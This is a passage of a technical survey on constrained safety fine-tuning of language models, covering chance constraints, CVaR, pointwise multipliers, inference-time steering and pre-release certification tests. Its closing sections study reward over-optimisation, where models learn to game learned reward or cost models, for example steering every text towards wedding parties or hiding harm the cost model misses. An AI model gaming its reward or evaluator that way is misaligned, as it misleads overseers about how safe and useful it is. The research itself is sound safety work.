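This is the smallest correction that reduces g's rate of increase to the permitted rate. For example, suppose the task direction would raise g at a rate of 3, the permitted rate is 1, and ‖∇g‖² is 4. Then λ is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5, and the corrected direction raises g at a rate of 1.

Here λ serves as a multiplier, but training recomputes it at each step instead of accumulating past violations. Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to one divided by the learning rate, so g should be at or below zero after each step if the constraint is roughly linear over that step. The guarantee requires exact values of g and its gradient, but the experiments estimated both from ten safety examples at a time.

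An ordinary multiplier with the same constraint on Qwen-3.5-4B led to more harmful answers than the corrected gradient after training on mathematics (38% against 30%) and slightly more after news classification (35% against 32%). The results for sentiment classification were about equal.

#### Results with poisoned data

Entesari and Fazlyab fine-tuned three models on three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news by topic and solving school mathematics problems. Half of the 1,000 training examples for each task were harmful. They then gave each model 700 harmful prompts and used a moderation classifier to flag harmful answers. The ranges cover the averages for the three tasks:

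| Model | Flagged before fine-tuning | Flagged after, no defence | Flagged after, with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 35% | 55–64% | 34–36% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 55% | 67–68% | 54–55% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79% | 89–92% | 78–79% |

The constraint kept harm close to its starting level in all nine cases. On sentiment and news, accuracy stayed within about five percentage points of that from undefended training or exceeded it. But on mathematics, the smallest model reached only 27% accuracy, compared with 63% from undefended training.

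However, the constraint is relative to the starting model, and the starting models gave flagged answers to between 35% and 79% of the harmful prompts. For the two larger models, the preliminary safety training had raised the share of flagged answers, from 43% to 55% in one and from 55% to 79% in the other.

Limiting how much safe answers degrade is also an imperfect way to limit harm. When Entesari and Fazlyab varied α between 1% and 20% on one task, the share of flagged answers stayed between 30% and 32%, with no clear trend. When they applied constrained fine-tuning with the same settings to a safer version of Qwen-3.5-4B, the share rose from 20% to 35–38%. They suggest that the likelihood of the safety examples doesn't capture everything that made this version safer, and that this version may need a tighter threshold.

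The average here covers 5,000 fixed examples from BeaverTails, a public dataset of safe and unsafe answers, not answers the model generates. The 700 test prompts come from another part of the same dataset, so the results show that the protection carries over to new prompts of a similar kind. The experiments don't test the same algorithm with a limit on the plain average, so they can't show how much the chance constraint itself contributed.

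### Limiting the worst share of answers

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over a chosen fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 5%. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) describes how a safety constraint can cap CVaR. In the example with 95% of answers at −2 and 5% at +20, the worst 5% have an average cost of 20, so the model fails any CVaR limit below 20.

A limit on CVaR, here the average cost of the worst 5% of answers, implies a chance constraint, even when costs can be negative. The lowest cost among those answers can't exceed their average. So if that average is at most 3, at most 5% of all answers can have a cost above 3.

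Low scores can still offset high ones within the chosen share. Suppose 1% of answers score +20 and the rest score −2. The worst 20% then includes the 1% at +20 and another 19% at −2, which gives an average of −0.9. The model would pass a limit of zero on the worst 20%, just as the earlier model passed a limit on the overall average. A smaller share prevents this but leaves fewer answers to estimate from. The worst 1% of 10,000 answers is only 100.

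It also matters whether the developer pools the answers to all prompts before finding the worst ones. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead finds the worst share of answers to each prompt separately, then averages over training prompts.

Two hypothetical models each receive a cost of 20 for a harmful answer and −2 for a safe one. One gives a harmful answer 1% of the time on every prompt, while the other always gives a harmful answer on 1% of prompts and never on the rest.

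| | Worst 5% of all answers pooled | Worst 5% for each prompt, then averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Harm spread evenly over prompts | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Harm confined to 1% of prompts | 2.4 | −1.78 |

Averaging over prompts lets low harm on some prompts offset high harm on others. A model that always fails on one topic can therefore have a lower average harm than one that fails occasionally on every topic.

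Liu and colleagues also use CVaR as the objective, not as a constraint. Their method trains a single model to improve its worst answers as far as possible, without a stated limit for the developer to check. The user can choose the share of worst answers the model focuses on.

The experiments show that models with similar overall scores can differ greatly in their worst answers. They used an earlier method to train two versions of a small, 70-million-parameter language model, one to improve the worst 90% of its answers and the other to improve the worst 10%. A learned cost model then scored answers to safety prompts, with higher scores meaning safer answers. On the worst 80% of answers, the 90% version averaged 8.7 and the 10% version 9.1. On the worst 20%, they averaged 5.6 and 8.5. The adjustable model, when set to the share being measured, averaged 9.2 on the worst 80% and 8.5 on the worst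 20%.

### Comparing whole cost distributions

Stochastic dominance compares two models at every level of cost, not only on average or in the worst cases. A new model's costs are stochastically smaller than a reference model's if, for every cost r, its share of answers with a cost above r is no higher than the reference model's. An increase in very harmful answers would violate this condition, however safe the other answers became.

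An equivalent definition uses quantiles. The quantile Q(q) is the cost that a fraction q of answers don't exceed, so 90% of answers have a cost of at most Q(0.9). The new model's costs are stochastically smaller than the reference model's if its Q(q) is no higher at any q.

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, build a constraint from this idea. They add up the amounts by which the new model's quantiles are lower and require the total to reach a chosen number κ:

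∫ max(Q_ref(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ

This constraint doesn't enforce dominance, because quantiles that get worse count as zero. Suppose every answer from the reference model has a cost of 0, while 95% of the new model's answers have a cost of −12 and 5% have a cost of +20. The total improvement is 0.95 × 12 = 11.4, which satisfies a requirement of 10 even though the worst 5% of answers have become far more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues' guarantee of lower risk therefore holds only if the increases in cost are small or absent. They report that these increases typically approach zero by the end of training.

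If no quantile gets worse, the total improvement equals the fall in average cost. The constraint then requires only that average cost fall by κ, which an ordinary constraint on expected cost could also require.

#### Giving more weight to the worst answers

To put more emphasis on high costs, Chittepu and colleagues multiply the improvement at each quantile by a weight w(q). This connects the constraint to spectral risk measures, which are weighted averages of a model's costs:

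risk = ∫ w(q) Q(q) dq

The weights must be non-negative, add up to 1 and never decrease as the cost rises. Equal weights give the ordinary average, and putting all the weight evenly on the worst 10% gives CVaR. For the model with 95% of answers at −2 and 5% at +20, the choice of weights changes the result considerably:

| Weights | Risk |
|---|---|
| Equal for all answers | −0.9 |
| Rising steadily from the cheapest answer to the costliest | 0.15 |
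| Only the worst 10% | 9 |
| Only the worst 5% | 20 |

If no quantile gets worse, the weighted constraint guarantees that the corresponding risk falls by at least κ. Value at risk (VaR) instead puts all the weight on a single quantile. This model's VaR at the 90% point is −2, because VaR doesn't depend on the answers beyond that point. VaR fits into the same training method, although it isn't a spectral risk measure.

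Training is still Lagrangian, with a multiplier that rises when the total improvement is below κ. Chittepu and colleagues used it on Qwen2.5-3B, with κ set to 10. The reference model's average cost was close to zero, so they gave Safe RLHF a comparable limit of −10. The cost model from training judged the answers, and the figures are averages over three runs:

| Training | Safe answers |
|---|---|
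| Reference model | 55% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% |
| Dominance constraint, equal weights | 92% |
| Dominance constraint, VaR | 88% |
| Dominance constraint, steadily rising weights | 94% |
| Dominance constraint, CVaR of the worst 10% | 97% |

Three other weightings that emphasise high costs gave about 96%. The equal-weights version did no better than Safe RLHF, which fits the argument that equal weights reduce the constraint to a limit on the average. Results varied between runs by about 5 percentage points for the equal-weights version and about 10 for the VaR version.

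The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, but more of its answers were safe and its worst answers had lower costs. A developer who chose the model with the lower average cost would have picked the one with more unsafe answers. The CVaR version was somewhat less helpful, with its answers receiving a higher reward than Safe RLHF's less than half the time.

The method pools the costs of answers to all training prompts, so the constraint depends on how many answers have each cost but not on which prompts led to them. Suppose medical questions make up 4% of prompts, and the reference model gives harmful answers to 5% of prompts, spread evenly over all topics. The new model gives equally harmful answers to every medical question and harmless answers to everything else. Its costs are stochastically smaller than the reference model's, because only 4% of its answers are harmful, so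 it passes any test of dominance.

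## Can a constraint be made to hold on every input?

Training on a finite sample can't make a constraint hold on every input. If a developer imposes the constraint on each training example separately, then under the theory's assumptions the model will, with high probability, satisfy it on all but a small share of the training distribution. A check that runs while the model is in use can cover every input, but it controls only the quantity it measures, which may be a poor measure of harm.

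### One multiplier per example

In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero and colleagues replace the limit on the average with a pointwise constraint:

minimise E[ℓ₀(z)] subject to ℓ(z) ≤ c for almost every z

Here z is an example (a prompt with its label or answer), ℓ₀ is the main loss, ℓ is the constrained quantity, and c is the limit on ℓ. "Almost every" means all except a set of probability zero.

A limit on the average needs only one multiplier. A pointwise constraint needs a multiplier λ(z) for every example, and the Lagrangian becomes

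L = E[ℓ₀(z)] + E[λ(z) · (ℓ(z) − c)]

During training, an example's multiplier rises while the model exceeds the limit on that example and falls while the model is under it. The chat model in the first section was harmless on 99% of prompts but always harmful on questions about drug doses. It meets a 1% limit on average harm, so a single multiplier would stop rising. With a separate multiplier for each example, the ones for drug questions would keep rising while the rest fell to zero.

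The multipliers reweight the data, giving an example z with probability D(z) the weight W(z) = λ(z)D(z). At the best multipliers, W(z) measures how much the developer could gain by loosening the limit at z. The weight therefore concentrates on the examples where the limit is hardest to meet, and is zero where the model is well within the limit.

Rearranging gives λ(z) = W(z)/D(z), so rare examples need large multipliers. Suppose two topics each carry a total weight of 0.5, but one makes up half of all prompts and the other makes up 1%. The multipliers average 1 on the first topic and 50 on the second.

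### Why rare examples are hard to learn from

Boero and colleagues show that the obvious procedure, imposing the limit on every training example, can learn very slowly, even if sample averages converge to expectations for every model in the class.

In their example, the model is a single number θ with a loss of (θ − 1)². The constraint is θ ≤ x for almost every x, where x is a random number between 0 and 1 that can fall arbitrarily close to 0. The best feasible choice is therefore θ = 0, with a loss of 1. Training on a sample, which contains only some values of x, sets θ to the smallest value in that sample.

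The size of the error depends on how often small values occur. The table compares evenly spread values with a distribution in which the probability of a value below x is e^(1 − 1/x), which makes small values extremely rare. The figures are medians over possible samples.

| Examples | θ, values evenly spread | Error in the loss | θ, small values rare | Error in the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0007 | 0.001 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
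| 1,000,000 | 0.0000007 | 0.000001 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

When small values are rare, a thousand times as much data reduces the error by less than half. For other distributions the error falls even more slowly, so no single rate of learning holds for all distributions.

The trained model still meets the limit almost everywhere. It fails only if x is smaller than every value in the sample. With 1,000 examples, the probability of this is typically below 0.1% under either distribution. But the loss looks much lower than the true constraint allows, and the worst violation can reach 0.12.

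This happens because all the weight W sits at x = 0, a point with probability zero, so the multiplier there is infinite. Boero and colleagues rule this out by assuming that no optimal multiplier exceeds some number γ. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, the value of the dual problem on the sample is then within 2ζ₀ + γζ of its true value, where ζ₀ and ζ are the sampling errors for the main loss and the constrained quantity. If γ is 50, as for the rare topic above, a sampling error of 0.01 in the constrained quantity could shift the dual value by 0.5.

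### What the theorem guarantees

Boero and colleagues prove two bounds for a model that solves the sample problem, including a neural network. With probability at least 1 − 5δ:

Pr[ℓ(z) ≤ c] ≥ 1 − ζ_I

|E[ℓ₀(z)] − P*| ≤ Δ + 3ζ₀ + γζ

Here ζ_I is the sampling error in the share of examples that meet the limit, and P* is the lowest expected loss of any feasible model. The term Δ is the approximation gap that arises when a network can't match every blend of the models in its class. As in the theorem for average limits, this gap affects only the loss.

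Training therefore imposes a pointwise constraint, but the theorem guarantees only a chance constraint, meaning that the limit holds on at least a share 1 − ε of the distribution. The theorem doesn't bound the size of the violations on the remaining inputs, which could all be questions about drug doses.

For large networks, even this share is hard to guarantee. The error ζ_I has to cover every model in the class at once, so the VC formula from the section on constrained learning theory would put the guaranteed share far below zero.

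The theorem also assumes that training solves the sample problem, meeting the limit on every training example. Developers usually solve the dual problem instead. For the dual problem, Boero and colleagues state only that some minimiser of the Lagrangian meets the limit on a share 1 − ζ_I, and training may return a different minimiser. Even this weaker claim is probably too strong, because each training example is now a separate constraint. The earlier case of the harmful model and the leaky model shows that, with several constraints, every minimiser can break at least one.

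### Relaxing the limit for the hardest examples

Some training examples may be mislabelled or have constraints that are impossible to satisfy. Their multipliers would keep growing and could distort the model's behaviour on everything else. Boero and colleagues propose clipping, which caps each multiplier at a chosen value γ.

They show that clipping gives the dual of a relaxed problem, in which each example may exceed its limit by some amount u(z) at a cost of γ per unit:

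minimise E[ℓ₀(z)] + γ · E[|u(z)|] subject to ℓ(z) ≤ c + u(z) for almost every z

The developer doesn't have to calculate u. This kind of penalty tends to relax the constraint on a few examples, possibly by a lot, and leave it unchanged on the others.

A larger cap γ enforces the original limit more closely. In the example with θ and evenly spread values of x, the relaxed solution is θ = 2/(2 + γ). A cap of 18 gives θ = 0.1, which breaks the original limit on 10% of inputs. A cap of 198 reduces this to 1%, but it multiplies the sampling error by 198 instead of 18. With clipping, the proof of the guarantee about the share of inputs also no longer applies, because it assumes a model that meets the limit on every training example.

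Boero and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that predicts whether a team of AI agents will solve a coding problem. The problems came from two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, with far fewer HumanEval problems in the training data. HumanEval examples received larger multipliers, as the theory predicts. With multipliers capped at 1, accuracy was 10% higher on HumanEval and 0.7% lower on MBPP than with ordinary training.

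Without the cap, nearly every test example had a loss below 1.5. A loss of 1.5 means the classifier gave the correct answer a probability of only 22%, so a model can avoid very large losses and still make mistakes.

### Refusing every unsafe prompt

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, apply pointwise constraints to language models. For their safety task, they started with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model that followed instructions but refused none of the harmful test prompts. They then trained it to stay close to its original behaviour on ordinary requests, subject to two requirements:

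- On every unsafe prompt, the probability of a standard refusal must be at least ε_U.
- On every safe prompt, the probability of that refusal must be at most ε_H.

The second requirement prevents the model from becoming safe by refusing everything. A network can calculate the exact probability of a given sentence, so this method doesn't need sampled answers or a cost model during training.

However, a model can meet the constraint on a prompt without being almost certain to refuse it. In practice, Hounie and colleagues set a minimum for the refusal's average log-probability per token. One threshold they tested for unsafe prompts was −0.24, which allows a ten-token refusal to have a total probability as low as e^(−2.4), or about 9%. The model might also refuse with different wording, but the constraint doesn't measure that.

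#### How much work do the multipliers do?

The training method uses an augmented Lagrangian with a separate multiplier and squared penalty for each example. This adds almost no computing time, because training already calculates each example's violation and each multiplier is a single number.

In the safety task, the squared penalty had a weight of 1,000 and the multipliers had a step size of 1. If the model exceeds the limit on an example by 0.1, the squared penalty pushes against the violation with a strength of 2 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 200. The multiplier changes only once per pass through the data, so ten passes with the same violation would add just 1 to it. The safety results are therefore mainly evidence for penalising each example's violation separately and provide little evidence about the multipliers.

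Hounie and colleagues also let training relax each limit by an amount u, adding β times the average of u² to the training objective. Because squaring penalises large relaxations heavily, this version tends to spread small relaxations over many examples, whereas clipping concentrates them on a few. The relaxation has the same effect as shrinking the multipliers and replacing the penalty weight α with αβ/(α + β). With α = 1,000 and β = 20, the weight falls to about 20, so the relaxed version is close to a much lighter penalty on each example.

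#### Results on the hardest examples

Hounie and colleagues compared pointwise constraints against two alternatives, a fixed penalty and a constraint on the average. Besides safety, they tested search ranking and tool use. In search ranking, the model had to score the correct passage above each wrong one by a set margin, while preferring short passages. In tool use, it had to choose between actions such as calling a tool and asking the user for missing information. The table shows the average constraint score for the worst 5% of test examples and the average main loss. Lower is better for both, but the scales differ between tasks.

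| Task | Measure | Fixed penalty | Average constraint | Pointwise constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search ranking | Worst 5% | 105 | 120 | 2.4 |
| Search ranking | Main loss | 33 | 42 | 8.2 |
| Tool use | Worst 5% | 16 | 18 | 9.4 |
| Tool use | Main loss | 8.2 | 7.0 | 7.5 |
| Safety | Worst 5% | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Safety | Main loss | 1.9 | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Pointwise constraints greatly improved the worst cases in all three tasks. They also gave the lowest main loss in two of them, which is possible because a single multiplier constrains easy examples more than necessary. But they didn't make the limit hold on every test example. In search ranking, where a positive score is a violation, the worst 5% of examples still had a positive score on average.

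A heavier fixed penalty can also reduce the worst violations. When Hounie and colleagues raised the penalty weight in search ranking from 0.1 to 10, the average violation in the worst 5% fell from 224 to 21. That average was still well above the result for pointwise constraints, and the main loss rose from 2.4 to 81.

#### Safety on new prompts

The next table shows how the safety-trained models behaved. The win rate compares their answers with the original model's on ordinary requests, so 50% means equally good. The refusal column covers held-out harmful prompts from BeaverTails, which also supplied the unsafe training prompts. The last column uses prompts from a different dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, and gives the share of answers that a cost model judged harmless.

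| Training | Win rate | Refusals | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 0.0% | 29.9% |
| Average constraint, loosest limit | 49.6% | 39.7% | 56.8% |
| Average constraint, strictest limit | 41.2% | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| Pointwise constraints | 45.0% | 99.8% | 96.6% |
| Pointwise, relaxed with β = 20 | 46.8% | 73.0% | 76.6% |
| Pointwise, relaxed with β = 5 | 49.9% | 21.0% | 45.8% |

In this table, the average constraint was as safe as the pointwise one when its limit was strict enough, but it reduced helpfulness more. Pointwise constraints may also be more reliable, because in a separate set of results 78% of answers were harmless under the strictest average constraint, give or take 30 percentage points, compared with 96% under the pointwise version, give or take 2. Relaxing the limits recovered most of the lost helpfulness but greatly reduced safety.

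The PKU-SafeRLHF result is encouraging because the model hadn't trained on that dataset. But it is a mild test, since many of the same researchers built both datasets, which contain similar kinds of harmful request. The cost model still classified about one answer in thirty as harmful.

Generalisation also depended on the training data. When Hounie and colleagues trained on PKU-SafeRLHF, pointwise constraints changed the model's probabilities on the training examples but hardly affected those on held-out examples. They then built a training set from BeaverTails, keeping only examples labelled by more than two annotators, all of whom agreed, and limiting it to three common kinds of harm. The results in the tables come from this cleaner and narrower dataset. They don't prove a bound for new prompts, so the evidence for generalisation is experimental.

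### Enforcing a limit while the model is in use

A developer can also leave the model's weights unchanged and intervene as it generates an answer. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* does this with a Lagrange multiplier, λ. For each prompt, the model writes several complete answers and the system returns the one with the highest value of reward − λ × cost. The developer sets λ beforehand on a small set of prompts, by solving the same one-variable dual problem as Huang and colleagues' one-shot method.

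The system scores every answer, but it uses the same multiplier for all prompts, and the target is still a limit on expected cost. The theorem gives a very loose bound on the error in the multiplier. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, β is 1, and the search for λ runs from 0 to 2, the developer would need nearly seven billion answers per prompt to bring one of the bound's error terms below 1.

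Choosing among a few answers also differs from sampling from the ideal policy. With only one answer to choose from, the multiplier has no effect. If the model gives harmful answers to some prompt 90% of the time, a sample of eight answers will be entirely harmful 43% of the time, and the system will return one of them unless the developer adds a fallback such as a refusal. The same score can guide the choice of each token, but the paper describes that version as a heuristic because the expected-cost calculation applies only to complete answers.

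In tests on BeaverTails prompts, the calibrated multiplier kept average cost within the limit, while smaller multipliers let it exceed the limit. However, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the answers hardly changed whether the multiplier was zero, the calibrated value or much larger. The paper attributes this to GPT-4o-mini's tendency to merge helpfulness and harmlessness into one judgement. It also warns that the multiplier may be wrong if the calibration prompts differ from those in deployment.

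#### Constraining the model's internal state

Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, apply a constraint inside the network. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, h. Chen and colleagues use texts labelled safe or unsafe to learn a region of safe representations with flat sides, called a polytope. Each side corresponds to an inequality:

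φₖ · f(h) ≤ ξₖ

The function f transforms the representation so that different sides can respond to different kinds of harm. Training determines φₖ and ξₖ. Before the model produces each token, the method checks whether h lies inside the region. If h is outside, the method searches for the closest point inside and continues from there.

If the method found that point exactly, the inequalities would hold at every token for every input, whatever the deployment distribution, which none of the training methods above can guarantee. To save time, Chen and colleagues take only a few steps towards the closest point, so the corrected representation may still lie outside the region. The inequalities also constrain numbers inside the network, and an answer can be harmful even when those numbers are in the permitted region. On test data, the learned regions misclassified between 9% and 16% of examples,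 depending on the model.

They tested the method against nine kinds of attack, having trained it on examples from only the three most effective ones for each model:

| Model | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks, with the method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 12.9% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-8B | 55.8% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 27.6% | 11.8% |

Steering hardly changed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Rejecting every request that the polytope classified as unsafe, by contrast, lowered Ministral-8B's score from 63.4% to 28.5%. But under many attacks, steering made that model's answers incoherent, and an incoherent answer can count as a successful defence without being useful.

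Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks a rigorous theory. Existing results on learning polytopes from samples rely on strong assumptions that are hard to verify for language models, so those results don't yet bound how often a representation inside the region leads to a harmful answer.

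## Can a test before release certify the constraint?

A test on fresh prompts can certify, at a confidence level the developer chooses, that the average score from a cost model is within a limit. The result applies to the distribution from which the prompts were drawn. A limit on harm itself is harder to certify, because the developer must also know how often the cost model is wrong about the finished model's answers.

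### Meeting the limit on the training sample

Suppose training works perfectly and the harm rate on the training sample is exactly 1%. *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (Xue, Sun and Yurochkin, 2023) proves that the true harm rate then exceeds 1% with a probability that approaches one half as the sample grows.

This happens because the most helpful model usually causes as much harm as the constraint allows, so training stops right at the limit. The true rate differs from the sample rate by a random error that is about as likely to be positive as negative. More data makes the error smaller, but no less likely to be positive. With 10,000 prompts and a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, the true rate exceeds 1.16% about one time in twenty.

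The proof assumes smooth losses, a unique best model, and a number of weights that stays fixed while the sample grows. A large network can also overfit its sample, so it would probably break the limit more than half the time.

A developer can correct for this by training to a stricter limit. The worst-case margin from constrained learning theory is too large for a 1% limit, so Xue and colleagues use a smaller one that depends on how much the model's own scores vary:

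sample average + z · (standard deviation / √N) ≤ limit

Here N is the number of prompts, and z is 1.645 for a 95% chance of meeting the true limit. With 10,000 prompts and a 1% limit, the harm rate on the sample must be at most 0.85%.

This version of the constraint is hard to train with, because it is usually not convex even when the original is. Xue and colleagues therefore require the original limit to hold under every reweighting of the sample up to a small size that depends only on z and N. The worst reweighting raises the average by almost exactly the margin. In the example, 85 of the 10,000 answers are harmful, and the worst reweighting counts each as about 1.18 answers, which brings the harm rate to 1%. Training can then use dual ascent as before.

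One experiment tested the method on a simple classifier that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The constraint limited how much the share of people predicted to be high earners could differ between men and women. Over 100 repetitions, a classifier that met the limit on its training sample met it on test data only about half the time. With margins designed for success rates of 60%, 75%, 90% and 95%, classifiers met the limit on test data about as often as intended. The 95% margin raised the classification error by about 2%.

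Margins need to be larger when there are several constraints. If a company sets ten independent limits, each with a margin that gives it a 95% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all ten is 60%. Without margins, each limit has about an even chance of being met, and the chance of meeting all ten is about one in a thousand.

### Testing the finished model

A developer can avoid most of these assumptions by testing the model on prompts that played no part in training. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add such a test to Safe RLHF and call the result HC-RLHF. It is a Seldonian algorithm, meaning that it returns an infeasible model with probability at most δ, a number the developer chooses. To keep that promise, the algorithm may also return "no solution found". It has four steps:

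1. The developer splits the prompts into a training set and a safety set.
2. Training maximises the reward subject to a pessimistic constraint, which requires the average cost plus K standard deviations to be at most the limit τ.
3. The trained model answers the prompts in the safety set, and the cost model scores the answers.
4. The developer computes an upper confidence bound on the expected cost. If the bound is at most τ, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the developer can keep using the old model.

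For m safety prompts, the bound is

U = average cost + t · (standard deviation / √m)

where t comes from Student's t-distribution and is about 1.28 for δ = 0.1 and a large m. Suppose the average cost on 4,000 safety prompts is −0.5, with a standard deviation of 10. Then U is about −0.3, and the model passes with a limit of 0. With only 400 prompts and the same average, U would be about +0.14 and the algorithm would return "no solution found".

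The algorithm returns an infeasible model only if the model's true expected cost is above τ but U is at most τ. In that case U is below the true expected cost, and a valid upper bound falls below the true value with probability at most δ. The algorithm therefore returns an infeasible model with probability at most δ.

Since the safety prompts are independent of the model, the proof needs no assumption about the network's size, the duality gap or the quality of the optimisation. But it assumes that users' prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. As printed, the algorithm compares the bound on the cost with zero instead of τ, so a developer with a negative τ must first subtract τ from each cost.

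#### What δ refers to

The guarantee limits how often the whole procedure returns an infeasible model. It doesn't mean that a model that passes the test is feasible with probability 1 − δ. Suppose every model that training produces is slightly over the limit. With δ = 0.1, up to 10% of them can pass the test, and every model the company releases is infeasible.

Repeated testing causes a similar problem. If a company trains ten infeasible models and tests each on fresh prompts, and each has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 65%. Testing each model at δ = 0.01 would keep this chance below 10%.

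Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) describe the same bias in *Conformal Policy Control*. When a developer estimates the risk of many candidates and picks the most heavily optimised one that looks safe, the choice favours candidates whose estimates happen to be too low. Their alternative starts from a model the developer already trusts and caps how many times likelier the new model can make any answer than the trusted one does. A cap near zero keeps the trusted model's behaviour, and a very high cap lets the new model behave freely. The method estimates the harm at each cap by reweighting the trusted model's past answers. It raises the cap only while every estimate so far, with a safety adjustment, stays within the limit. The guarantee holds for finite samples, but it covers only expected harm and depends on a stability condition.

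#### Normality and Hoeffding's inequality

The bound U is exact only if the average cost follows a normal distribution. This is usually a good approximation for a large sample, but it can fail when rare answers with very high costs make up much of the expected cost, because the sample may contain none of them.

Chittepu and colleagues also give a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, which does not assume normality but requires every cost to lie between two known numbers. As in constrained learning theory, the margin is the range of the costs times √(ln(1/δ) / (2m)). If costs lie between −20 and 20, this adds 0.68 to the average on 4,000 prompts, compared with 0.2 for the t-based bound. The model with an average cost of −0.5 would fail with this larger margin.

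### How many tests does a rare failure need?

The t-based bound breaks down if each answer scores 0 or 1 and the test finds no failures. The average and standard deviation are then both zero, so U is also zero, and the test appears to certify that the model never fails.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because e⁻³ is about 0.05. So after n tests with no failures, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

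By this rule, 300 answers without a failure certify a failure rate of at most 1%, 3,000 certify 0.1%, and about three million certify one in a million.

These are minimum numbers, and a model that meets the limit can easily fail such a short test. If the true harm rate is 0.5%, the chance of 300 harmless answers in a row is 22%. A developer who wants a good model to pass needs a longer test that allows some harmful answers.

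#### The evidence for HC-RLHF

The same calculation applies to the experiments on HC-RLHF. Chittepu and colleagues ran the whole procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, a small language model, with τ = 0 and δ = 0.1, and it never returned an infeasible model. Zero failures in 30 independent trials is compatible at 95% confidence with a true failure rate of up to about 9.5%, just under the 10% that the theorem allows. These trials were not fully independent, because each drew its 1,000 training examples from the same larger dataset.

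Every model in these trials passed the safety test. This is evidence that the pessimistic constraint works, but it doesn't show how well the test detects infeasible models.

A second experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on Llama3.2-3B, with 4,000 safety prompts and limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12. HC-RLHF produced a model that met the limit each time, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest limits. Each limit was tried only once, so the experiment gives little evidence of how often either method fails.

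The pessimistic constraint may explain the difference. With δ = 0.1, 4,000 safety prompts and batches of 128 answers, K is about 0.5. Training must then keep the average cost half a standard deviation below the limit, about 25 times the margin that the safety test requires. Safe RLHF might have met the two strictest limits if it had trained with a similar margin.

The extra caution didn't make the model less helpful. When GPT-4o-mini compared answers to 100 new prompts, it rated HC-RLHF's more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%.

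### What the cost model misses

HC-RLHF's high-confidence guarantee still concerns the expected score from the cost model, although *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes the guarantee as replacing the expected constraint.

Even the zero point of that score is arbitrary in HC-RLHF, because Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only on rankings and leave out the extra terms that Safe RLHF uses to fix the zero point. Adding 5 to every score wouldn't change any ranking, but it could turn a pass into a fail.

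A cost model with a meaningful zero still makes mistakes. Suppose it flags 0.5% of a model's answers as harmful, and all of those are harmful. The true harm rate is about 0.6% if the cost model misses 15% of harmful answers (0.5% / 0.85), but 5% if it misses 90% (0.5% / 0.1). Testing more prompts gives a more precise estimate of the flagged share, but it doesn't measure the share of harmful answers that the cost model misses.

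A miss rate of 15% is realistic for a cost model on ordinary test data, since the final cost model in Safe RLHF misclassified about 14% of answers. Training can then push the miss rate much higher, because the constraint penalises only the harm the cost model detects. If harmful answers get more reward than harmless ones, training reduces the harmful answers the cost model catches and increases those it misses.

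The formula for the best policy shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 1% of the starting model's answers are harmful, and the cost model misses 15% of those. Harmful answers earn 0.34 more reward than harmless ones, and the weight β on drift from the starting model is 0.1. The extra reward raises the ratio of missed harmful answers to harmless ones by a factor of exp(0.34/0.1), or about 30. The Lagrange multiplier rises until the cost model flags only 0.5% of answers.

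| Answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 99% | 95.2% |
| Harmful and flagged | 0.85% | 0.5% |
| Harmful and missed | 0.15% | 4.3% |

The flagged share has fallen from 0.85% to 0.5%, while the true harm rate has risen from 1% to almost 5%. A test on held-out prompts wouldn't reveal the increase, because it uses the same cost model.

### Evidence from optimising against learned scores

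Researchers call this problem over-optimisation when it affects reward models. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts an early case in which a team at OpenAI trained a language model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. Descriptions of wedding parties scored unusually well, so the model learned to steer every text towards a wedding party.

To study over-optimisation, researchers usually use a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. They train a smaller reward model on data labelled by the gold model, then track both models' scores as they train a language model against the smaller one. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) summarises the usual result, in which the smaller model's score almost always keeps rising, while the gold score rises at first and then often falls.

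Recent experiments still find this gap. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), Wang, Du and colleagues trained small language models against learned reward models and found that 41% to 66% of the gain in learned reward had no matching gain in gold reward. The gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, probably because of the penalty on drift. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), where the reward came from written grading criteria for medical answers, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training score climbed to 72%.

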